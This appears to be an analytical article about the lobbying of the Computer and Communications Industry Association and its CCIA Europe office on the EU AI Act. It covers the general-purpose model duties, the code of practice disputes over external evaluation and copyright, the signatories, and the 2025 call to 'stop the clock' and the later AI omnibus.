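# Matt Schruers, CCIA and the EU AI Act

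## Who CCIA speaks for and what the AI Act asks of model providers

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association for technology companies, based in Washington and led by Matt Schruers, its president and chief executive. Its Brussels office, CCIA Europe, lobbies European Union institutions on issues including the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. CCIA objects mainly to the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. It argues that these rules are too heavy, that they came before the guidance companies needed, and that they are a barrier to American exports. It also argues that the code of practice meant to help companies follow the rules goes beyond the law.

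### The association and its spokespeople

CCIA dates from 1972 and says its members employ more than 1.6 million people and invest more than $100 billion in research and development. CCIA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over a Texas app store law, names Google, Amazon and Apple as members. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), sent to the White House science office the same month, also lists Meta as a member and credits Google researchers with the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. All four companies have trained general-purpose AI models, so the EU's rules for such models directly affect them.

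They also help run the association. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists representatives from Google, Amazon and Apple, with Amazon's as vice chairman. The membership extends beyond model developers. The satellite company EchoStar also has a board seat, and CCIA has announced that Nscale, which builds data centres for AI, has joined the Brussels branch. Members that build products on other companies' models stand to gain from some of the duties described below, which entitle them to information.

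CCIA is a non-profit business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, and such groups are typically funded by their members' dues. Some of the companies that pay for its work on the AI Act would therefore save money if the rules were lighter. These companies also know better than most what compliance costs, which is a reason to take any evidence they supply seriously.

CCIA's Brussels office was small for a long time. For 2018, CCIA declared lobbying costs of €400,000 to €499,999 and the equivalent of four full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, which draws on the EU's lobby register. In 2026 the office announced five new hires, two in February and three in September.

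Schruers, a lawyer, joined CCIA from the firm Morrison & Foerster in 2005. He became vice president for law and policy in 2010 and chief operating officer in 2019 (CCIA, 2019). At the end of 2019 he succeeded Ed Black, who had led the association since 1995 and, according to CCIA (2019), stayed on its board. CCIA's *Matthew Schruers*, his official biography, lists his subjects as internet law, intellectual property, competition and international trade. He has taught intellectual property and internet law at Georgetown and American University for more than ten years.

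Schruers leaves most of CCIA's public comment on the AI Act to colleagues. Christian Borggreen headed the Brussels office when the Commission proposed the law in 2021. Daniel Friedlaender, a former European affairs director at the broadcaster Sky, took over in September 2023 (CCIA, 2023) and still held the post when *CCIA Europe Strengthens Brussels Team with Three New Appointments* quoted him (Peters, 2026). Boniface de Champris, the specialist on the Act, joined CCIA Europe in 2023 from a public affairs agency and had earlier worked in the World Trade Organization team of the Commission's Legal Service (Lexxion, *Boniface de Champris*). He became CCIA Europe's AI policy lead in February 2026 (CCIA, 2026). Jonathan McHale, who leads CCIA's trade work in Washington, handles the argument about exports. The statements from 2021 to 2024 discussed below came from Borggreen, de Champris or the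 association as a body, and none carries Schruers' name.

### What providers of general-purpose models must do

Most of the AI Act concerns AI *systems*, which are finished products with a purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers the *models* inside them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, a general-purpose model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. Large generative models usually qualify.

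Article 53 of the Act contains four duties for every provider of such a model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market:

- Draw up technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these rules.
- Give information to downstream developers, the companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can and cannot do.
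- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect notices by which rights holders refuse the use of their works for training.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

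The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These are serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on one model. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold.

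Article 55 adds four duties for this class. Providers must evaluate the model by standardised methods, which includes deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the machines it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. A company can meet most of Article 53 with paperwork it ought to have anyway, but Article 55 requires continuing tests, judgements about rare and severe events, and staff who can do both.

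The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them with fines began on 2 August 2026, with a ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into line. The AI omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems but not those for model providers.

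### The risk-based approach, and CCIA's use of it

The AI Act takes a "risk-based approach", which Recital 26 describes as matching the type and content of rules to the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 applied this approach to uses of AI. It banned a few practices and classed systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, as high-risk, which meant they had to meet strict requirements before sale. Chatbots had to tell people that they were talking to a machine. The proposal left nearly all other uses free of new duties and had no chapter on models.

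CCIA liked this design. "We are encouraged by the EU's risk-based approach," Borggreen said on the day, in a CCIA statement that also asked for clarification and less red tape. CCIA's requests became more specific a year later, in April 2022, when the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the file published a first draft of amendments. CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asked for a narrower definition of AI, bans only on specific uses clearly contrary to fundamental rights, and a high-risk category limited to systems with a significant impact on fundamental rights, health or safety. Borggreen warned against over-regulating "entire categories of technologies". ChatGPT was not released until seven months later, so CCIA did not adopt its preference for regulating uses in order to protect chatbots.

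Parliament adopted its position on the Act on 14 June 2023. CCIA's *AI Act* (2023) called Parliament's changes "a clear departure from the Act's original risk-based approach". The association objected that Parliament had extended requirements meant for high-risk cases to many useful applications with little or no risk. It also argued that lawmakers should not write rules for particular innovative systems only because they attract media attention. It did not name the systems, but Parliament had just added duties for "foundation models", its name for what the final law calls general-purpose models. Later that year, de Champris openly faulted the EU for focusing on the technology rather than its applications, according to Digital Watch's *Tech trade association criticises EU and US approach to AI regulation*, which also described Parliament's draft as risk-based.

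CCIA was half right on the first ground. Parliament did lengthen the high-risk list, for instance by adding the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, which would have affected Meta among others. But it also added a filter, so that a listed system would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The filter was close to the limit CCIA had requested in April 2022, though CCIA did not mention it in June 2023.

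The second ground raises a question of principle about whether a law can regulate a model, rather than its uses, and still regulate by risk.

CCIA's position has merit because the 2021 design judged a product's risk by its purpose, and a model that can draft a poem or screen a job applicant has no single purpose. Rules that apply before anyone has chosen a purpose will cover harmless uses as well as harmful ones. France, Germany and Italy took a similar view in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risks lay in the application of AI, not in the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties backed by fines.

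The lawmakers had two answers, which remain in the recitals of the final Act. One is that the model's developer holds information that other companies need. A company that sells hiring software built on someone else's model must show that its product is accurate and robust, and it cannot do so if the developer tells it nothing. Parliament added in 2023 that such companies had no control over how the developer built the model, and it wanted a fairer division of responsibility between the two. The member states had seen a similar gap earlier, and their position of December 2022 provided for extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems.

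The other answer concerns harms that no list of uses would cover. Recital 110 mentions major accidents, help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of human control over a model. Nobody markets a product for making nerve agents, but if a model can give real help with making them, the danger exists as soon as people have access to the model, whatever its developer says it is for. The developer is best placed to test for that danger and reduce it.

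This second answer seems decisive for the most capable models. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, without tying it to a declared use. CCIA had supported regulation by use since 2021 and treated it as the same thing as regulation by risk, but the rules for models with systemic risk regulate by risk without regulating by use.

The charge fits the basic duties in Article 53 better. They apply to any general-purpose model, even if nobody has found it dangerous, and are justified mostly as ways to supply information and protect copyright. They can be defended on those grounds, but "risk-based" is a generous description. The computing threshold is also open to criticism, because the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do, and becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.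 CCIA's warning that rules aimed at particular systems would become outdated has some force here. Lawmakers responded by letting the Commission change the threshold and letting providers whose models exceed it contest their classification.

The final law was also milder on this point than the text CCIA had attacked, which made it an improvement by CCIA's own principle. Parliament's version would have required providers of foundation models of any size to identify and mitigate foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The compromise of December 2023 kept risk assessment and mitigation only for the top class of models and left the rest with documentation, information and copyright duties.

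When the member states' diplomats approved the text on 2 February 2024, CCIA Europe no longer spoke of an abandoned approach. In a statement that day, De Champris called the vote an important step but said that "many of the new AI rules remain unclear" and could slow the development and roll-out of AI in Europe (CCIA, 2024). He did not say which rules he meant. The complaint was fair for general-purpose models, at least. Article 53 required a training-data summary on a template that did not yet exist. Article 55 required companies to assess systemic risks without specifying how, and the Act left most of that detail to a code of practice due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began.

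## The claim that the code of practice is too heavy and exceeds the law

The code of practice is voluntary, and model providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Since 2024, CCIA Europe has objected that some of the code's measures are too burdensome for what they achieve, and that some have no basis in the Act, whether or not they are burdensome.

CCIA Europe often argues both that the code is too heavy and that it exceeds the law. In May 2025 it was one of ten associations behind EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, a joint statement that described several requirements in the draft code as unnecessarily complex, burdensome and beyond the scope of the Act, mostly without saying which fault belonged to which requirement. The two objections need different evidence, because a measure's cost doesn't determine whether it has a legal basis. Showing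 that the code is too heavy requires cost figures, or at least a comparison with what companies already do. Showing that it exceeds the law requires comparing its text with the Act.

Boniface de Champris, not Schruers, spoke for the association on each draft discussed below.

### CCIA Europe's part in the drafting

Before the code had a draft, CCIA Europe commissioned a study of it from Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini. CCIA's *Designing the AI Act Code of Practice* (2024) presented the study on 4 September 2024. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, Padova and Thess (2024) made ten recommendations. They wanted the code to follow international approaches such as the G7's code of conduct, give clear guidance on the Act's duties, and avoid interpreting copyright law. They also wanted firm milestones, enough time to comment and a larger role for model providers. They worried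 about procedure because of earlier EU codes. Six years after the EU's data protection law took effect, regulators had approved only two transnational codes under it, and legal commentators suspected that cost and slow procedures were to blame.

Padova and Thess based their case for a larger provider role on Article 56(3) of the Act, which allows the AI Office to invite model providers to participate in drawing up a code, while other stakeholders may support the process. They inferred that providers should get more chances to comment and that their comments should carry more weight. The wording does differ for the two groups, and providers know the technology best. But the extra weight is Padova and Thess's own inference, since the provision, as they quote it, is about who may take part and how. On their reading, a trade association that trains no models is one of the other stakeholders.

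Drafting started that September with about 1,000 participants. Independent experts chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Model providers also had their own workshops, which contributed to the text alongside the working groups, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). It is unclear whether CCIA Europe had a seat in any working group, as its statements on the drafts do not mention one. Associations could take part, since ACT (2024), another trade group, completed a feedback form that had a category for organisations acting on behalf of providers.

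CCIA Europe's harshest statement came on 19 December 2024, the day the second draft appeared. CCIA's *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) accused the drafters of reviving ideas that lawmakers had explicitly rejected, and gave as examples mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It cited no negotiating text for either. The example about company size is weak, because the final code bases its lighter reporting for small firms on Article 56(5) of the Act. Outside testing also predated the second draft, since The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quoted the first draft as requiring independent expert testing before deployment.

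The association also said that participants had only ten days to review the first draft. This is correct if only working days are counted, since the draft came out on 14 November and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a deadline of 28 November. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to review the second draft, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. That was almost twice as long, but the period included Christmas.

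Eight digital lobby groups argued again that January that the code went beyond the law. They told the Commission that it would add political or legislative requirements that the Act does not provide for, Stieffatre reported in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU*. Stieffatre did not name the groups, so it is unconfirmed whether CCIA Europe signed.

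According to Stieffatre's *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft came out in March, some weeks late, partly because of doubts about which companies would sign. De Champris saw only limited progress. He objected to "burdensome external risk assessments" and to copyright and transparency duties that he said would threaten trade secrets, Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) was more positive and expected businesses to find this draft more workable than the second.

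The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began. The European Commission had counted 16 safety and security commitments in the third draft, and the final text has ten. In CCIA's statement that day, De Champris acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined these measures, but he still called them overly prescriptive and disproportionate, giving external evaluations as his example. He also said that the copyright section had become worse and that companies needed more time.

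### External evaluation of the most capable models

The Act's wording mostly supports CCIA Europe on this point. *Article 55* requires evaluations to include adversarial testing and to use methods "reflecting the state of the art", but does not mention outside evaluators. The closest the Act comes is *Recital 114*, under which adversarial testing may take place, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret the law but impose no duties of their own.

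Where the law says "or", *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories both to test a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it. There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least about as safe as a reference model that meets the code's conditions. It also doesn't need them if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

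The best defence of this measure rests on the phrase "state of the art". By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all made outside evaluations part of their risk assessments before release, and a duty to keep up with the state of the art can reasonably grow with such practice. A company also has an incentive to be lenient when no one else tests its work. Even so, the phrase "as appropriate" left providers a choice that the code mostly removes, and CCIA Europe is right that the Act contains no general duty to use external evaluators. But this matters less than CCIA Europe suggests, because a provider can decline to sign the code and propose another adequate way to meet Article 55.

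CCIA Europe's objection to external assessments alternated between scope and burden. In December 2024 it said that lawmakers had rejected third-party assessment. De Champris called external assessments burdensome and disproportionate in March and July 2025, and the joint statement issued between those dates listed them among requirements that go beyond the Act.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators must also get computing power, engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Providing this time and support could delay a release if the developer has not planned for it. Developers that already bring in outside evaluators would have less to add.

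CCIA Europe wanted the independent assessment requirement removed, but it stayed. Outside observers disagreed about whether the third draft had strengthened or weakened it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Brussels arm of a digital rights group, said the draft had strengthened independent assessment. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, said it had severely restricted external audits.

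### Copyright complaints

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as amended in 2026, requires providers to adopt a copyright policy that must "in particular" respect rights holders' refusals, but it does not mention complaints. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) requires signatories to name a contact point and let rights holders complain electronically. Signatories must act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

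This mechanism was not new, although De Champris presented it as one of several new measures outside the Act's remit. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) had included it in March and traced it to a measure in the second draft. The final text added the duty to act. The third draft had required companies to accept complaints and allowed them to refuse unfounded or excessive ones, without saying how they should handle the rest.

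Whether complaint handling lies outside the Act depends on what it means to put a policy in place. A copyright policy does little for a publisher that has nobody to tell when a web crawler ignores its refusal, and the Act's words "in particular" imply that the policy can contain more than the one element the Act names. Padova and Thess themselves called the Act's duties for model providers "extremely vague", which makes it hard to argue that a measure exceeds the Act merely because the Act does not mention it. CCIA Europe does have a point about the subject of the complaints, which is breaches of the code's own copyright commitments. Signatories therefore have to answer to rights holders for promises that the Act did not require in those terms. Still, the objection that the code exceeds the Act seems weaker here than for external evaluation, where the code removed an alternative that the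 Act offered.

De Champris gave two more copyright examples. One was "specific requirements for search engines". This measure has the weakest connection to Article 53, but it only *encourages* companies that run a search engine to ensure that a site's refusal of AI training does not directly harm its indexing. It would matter most to Google, a CCIA member. The other example was the process for developing new ways to opt out of training. The third draft already included this process but asked only for "best efforts" to respect the resulting formats, whereas the final text firmly commits companies to comply with them.

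The copyright chapter became stricter in places, as CCIA Europe said. Companies must now exclude recognised piracy sites from their crawling, whereas the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to do so. CCIA Europe did not mention that the drafters had also removed a measure its members had reason to dislike. That measure required companies that trained on data gathered by others to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers had respected websites' instructions.

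### Whether signing leaves a company worse off

De Champris said in July 2025 that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". But the European Commission, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that proved compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

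A company that does not sign the code still has to comply with the Act. It must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of doing so, which could mean designing and defending its own method. If the Commission accepts internal testing alone, a non-signatory avoids the cost of outside evaluators, and de Champris is right about that measure. If officials use the code as their yardstick, the non-signatory does much the same work as a signatory and also has to justify its approach. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see which approach it takes in practice.

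The promise of legal certainty also has limits. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but not immunity. The safety and copyright chapters both state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the copyright chapter adds that adherence does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

There is no known independent estimate of what it costs to comply with the code. CCIA Europe's July statement called the burden disproportionate but gave no figure for money or staff time, and the Commission did not quantify the savings it promised. The available evidence is indirect. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from civil society groups, lists safety frameworks that Amazon, Google, Meta and six other companies had already published. The code requires signatories to adopt a document of this kind,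 so these companies had already done part of the work. That weakens the claim of disproportionate burden for the largest CCIA members, but it shows little about the cost of external evaluations or complaint handling, and less about the burden on smaller developers.

### Who signed

In December 2024 de Champris warned that developers' adherence to the code was "seriously at risk" without major improvements in the next draft. Euronews (2025) reported that on 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies that had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Google signed despite voicing concerns. Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach". TechInformed also found no Chinese companies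 on the list.

Of the four CCIA members described above as model developers, Amazon and Google signed the whole code, Meta rejected it, and Apple is not on the list of signatories.

| Company | CCIA member named in its 2025 filings | Position on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Signed in full |
| Google | Yes | Signed in full, with concerns |
| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| Apple | Yes | Not on the list |
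| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Not named there | Signed in full |
| xAI | Not named there | Signed the safety and security chapter only |

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, it listed 21 in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Eight signatories had left, none of them large developers, and one had joined.

Most leading Western developers therefore accepted a text that CCIA Europe still considered disproportionate. That counts against the claim that signing is a bad deal, since Amazon and Google could have refused, as Meta did. The evidence is not conclusive, because companies may sign to stay on good terms with a regulator, and Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The signatures also do not show that the December warning was empty, because De Champris had made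 it conditional on improvements and the drafters changed the text twice afterwards.

### The complaint that providers won too much

Many participants thought the drafters had listened too much to companies. In March 2025 CDT objected that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list of risks that providers could choose whether to assess. The second draft had also encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. CDT criticised the third for requiring publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

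The signatories of the 5Rights Foundation letter feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". If they were right, warnings like the one CCIA Europe issued in December were part of that pressure. Küsters argued that the third draft largely recorded what big American technology companies were already doing, and that weaker outside audits would favour dominant firms, which can more easily carry out audits in-house. This is nearly the opposite of CCIA Europe's complaint. If the code mostly records what those companies already do, it cannot be a heavy new burden on them, though it could be one for everyone else.

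Rights holders also attacked the copyright section, but for being too weak. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rights holders' group Rättighetsalliansen said that the draft had diluted the copyright measures and restricted the ability to complain. The duty to act on complaints, which de Champris listed among the changes for the worse, partly met that objection.

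The final text also restored some of what civil society had said was missing. Samwald and colleagues list risks to fundamental rights among the types that signatories must consider when identifying systemic risks, with privacy, discrimination and child sexual abuse material among the examples. But only four risks are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

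Several members of the European Parliament were still dissatisfied. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and Axel Voss accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to the provisions on public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. If so, providers had in practice something like the privileged position that Padova and Thess had recommended. Benifei said that Parliament's side had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that providers had won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the code.

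## The call to stop the clock and what came of it

The code's late arrival gave CCIA Europe an argument about timing as well as content. In June 2025 it asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, a slogan that covered several requests. Lawmakers could postpone the date on which a duty starts to apply. They could keep that date but delay enforcement, so that the duty binds companies but nobody can fine them yet for a breach. They could allow a grace period for products already on sale, while new products have to comply at once. Or they could rewrite the duty itself to change what companies must do.

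The Act already gave model providers some of this relief, with a year free of fines and a later deadline for models already on the market.

In early June, CCIA Europe (2025) combined several of these requests in its response to a Commission consultation on AI adoption. It asked the Commission to postpone the GPAI rules, along with other requirements whose technical standards were missing or late. It wanted authorities to let companies fix good-faith breaches before imposing penalties. It also wanted substantive changes, such as a narrower high-risk category for emotion-recognition software and the removal of references to copyright measures that reach outside the EU. Late guidance is a reason to give companies more time, but it does not affect whether emotion recognition in customer service is high-risk.

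### The appeal of 26 June 2025

When EU heads of state and government met in Brussels on 26 June, CCIA urged them to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". Its statement quoted Daniel Friedlaender and Boniface de Champris, not Schruers. CCIA argued that essential guidance was missing, that companies needed a finished framework and a fair period to comply, and that a rushed start would endanger a €3.4 trillion gain to the EU economy by 2030. De Champris wanted leaders to instruct the Commission to "pause and simplify", a request for lighter rules as well as more time.

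CCIA Europe was right that guidance was missing. The code of practice was nearly eight weeks late, and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the GPAI rules or the template for summaries of training data. All three came out in July. The standards for high-risk systems, which are technical specifications a company can follow to show that its system complies, were also late, but the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026.

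The appeal covered both gaps with a single pause, although they differed in length. Read literally, its wording would have delayed the GPAI duties until *all* missing elements were in place, including the high-risk standards, which CCIA Europe itself described as still missing in May 2026. A pause tied only to the GPAI documents might have lasted a few months.

### Where the €3.4 trillion comes from

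CCIA Europe attributed the €3.4 trillion figure to the Commission, which did use it in its call for evidence for the same consultation. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, criticised that use in its *Apply AI Strategy Submission of Evidence* (2025).

The number probably originated with Amazon, a CCIA member. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), commissioned Strand Partners' *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential in the Digital Decade* (2024), which reached €3.4 trillion by adding two estimates. The first was €2.8 trillion, from an earlier study for AWS by the consultancy Public First. According to Amazon's *Digital transformation can grow EU economy by 2.8 trillion euros*, this was the value that could come from the EU's Digital Decade, a set of 2030 targets for skills, infrastructure, public services and business technology. The second was €600 billion that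 Strand Partners expected from faster adoption of AI.

The total therefore measures the value of digital technology in general. AI's exact share is unclear because the Digital Decade targets include some use of AI, but it is far below the total. Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, put generative AI alone at $400 billion in McKinsey's *A time to be bold*, and reached about $3 trillion only by including cloud and other digital technologies. CCIA Europe read the figure as AI's own contribution, as did a World Economic Forum video summary, *More than a third of European businesses have adopted AI*, which also changed the euros to dollars.

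The €600 billion figure also depended on AI adoption continuing to grow by 32% a year. Strand Partners assumed this rate after finding that the share of European businesses using AI had risen from 25% to 33% in a year. A year later the share was 42%, according to Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake*. That was growth of 27%, so adoption was already growing more slowly than assumed when CCIA Europe made its appeal.

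ALLAI thought the projection too optimistic and cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so that estimate may be too low. But CCIA Europe's argument depends less on the size of the gain than on how much of it a delay would save, and neither AWS study compared starting the AI Act on time with starting it late.

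Some press reports of the appeal also cited a survey. Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters that more than two-thirds of European businesses struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. This figure, which CCIA Europe had not used in its statement, also came from AWS, whose 2025 report put the share at 68%. Strand Partners conducted the survey in the EU, the UK and Switzerland, according to Fortune's *Two-tier AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (2025).

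The survey measured how well businesses thought they understood the law. Very few of them could have been developers of general-purpose models, so the result is weak evidence about whether Google or Meta could comply in August 2025. It is better evidence about the high-risk rules, which affect many ordinary companies. Amazon added that businesses affected by the uncertainty planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than those that understood the rules. Of all these figures, this one comes closest to supporting CCIA Europe's third premise, though companies with little interest in AI may also be the ones that haven't studied the law.

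### Whether missing guidance justified a pause

The GPAI duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them, which removed much of the case for delay. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to this gap in July 2025, Kroet reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025). A company that first read the final code on 10 July had three weeks until its duties began, but almost thirteen months until the Commission could fine it. That is close to the period for good-faith mistakes that CCIA Europe had requested in June. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, called the supervision of providers during that year "very cooperative".

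The year without fines did not solve everything, because the duties were still law. A large company cannot comfortably tell its board or its customers that it will ignore a legal duty for twelve months. A developer that released a new model in early August 2025 also had to summarise its training data on a template little more than a week old. These seem good reasons for a few months' extension for the GPAI rules, but they do not justify an open-ended pause of the whole Act.

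Regulators can also ease a difficult start without changing the law. The lawyer Eduardo Ustaran pointed out in Andrews' *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that data protection authorities gave companies time to find a new legal basis for many data transfers after the EU's top court struck down the old one.

CCIA Europe's argument was much stronger for high-risk systems. Companies must meet detailed technical requirements for these systems, but the standards were not ready, and the Act set no comparable year between the start of the duties and the start of penalties. Most member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for supervision. Only eight had done so by March 2026, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

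### The companies' letter

A week after CCIA Europe's appeal, European business leaders made a similar request in an open letter, calling for a two-year "clock-stop". Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* dates the letter to 3 July 2025. According to Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, it came from the EU AI Champions Initiative and had 49 signatories. A passage quoted by Out-Law News shows that they wanted the delay to cover both the high-risk and GPAI duties.

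Some reports merged the letter with CCIA Europe's appeal. Particle News' *EU firms and politicians demand two-year pause on AI Act*, for example, presented CCIA Europe as a co-sender. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Airbus, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI among the signatories, but not CCIA Europe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple or Meta.

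The mistake gives the false impression that European manufacturers and banks backed CCIA Europe, and that its June appeal asked for a fixed two-year pause. The letter does strengthen CCIA Europe's case in one respect, because it shows that large American companies were not alone in complaining about the timetable. Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, had the same August deadline as Google.

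### The Commission's refusal and the case against delay

The Commission had seemed open to some postponement. On 5 June Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told ministers that "we should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late, Andrews reported. Czechia's deputy industry minister wanted a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. Stieffatre wrote in *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* that the idea was also gaining support in Poland and Germany by late June.

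On 4 July Regnier ruled out a pause. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," he told reporters. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that he based this on the legal deadlines in the Act. The Commission could not have moved those dates alone. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that any change would have to go back through the legislative process. CCIA Europe made its appeal with just over five weeks left, and the omnibus that eventually changed the Act took eight months from proposal to entry into force.

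More than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the European consumer group BEUC, wrote to Virkkunen on 9 July that a pause would undermine accountability. They also said nobody had produced "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work, according to Kroet. The history of the €3.4 trillion figure supports them on that point. But they were opposing simplification in general, and the missing standards were fairly good evidence for moving the high-risk dates.

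Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, accepted a short delay but told an IAPP event that a long one could deprive the law of the momentum it needs. Zenner's boss had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short, but Zenner worried about the precedent and thought it would be worse for the EU to look as if it gave up its plans at the first opposition. The campaign for delay complained of legal uncertainty, but Virkkunen said in June that talk of delay had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process.

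### What the AI omnibus changed

The GPAI duties took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned. On 19 November the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which negotiators agreed on in May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The omnibus moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explained that the delay was meant to allow standards, guidelines and national authorities to be ready first. CCIA Europe had made the same argument, and lawmakers accepted it where the evidence for it was strongest.

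CCIA Europe welcomed the postponement in *AI Omnibus*, a statement published on the day of the May deal, but called it "the bare minimum" because the standards were still missing. De Champris complained of "so few results" after so much effort. The association also faulted negotiators for rejecting simplifications in the Commission's November proposal. It singled out one that would have ended EU database registration for systems in a high-risk area that their providers judge not to be high-risk.

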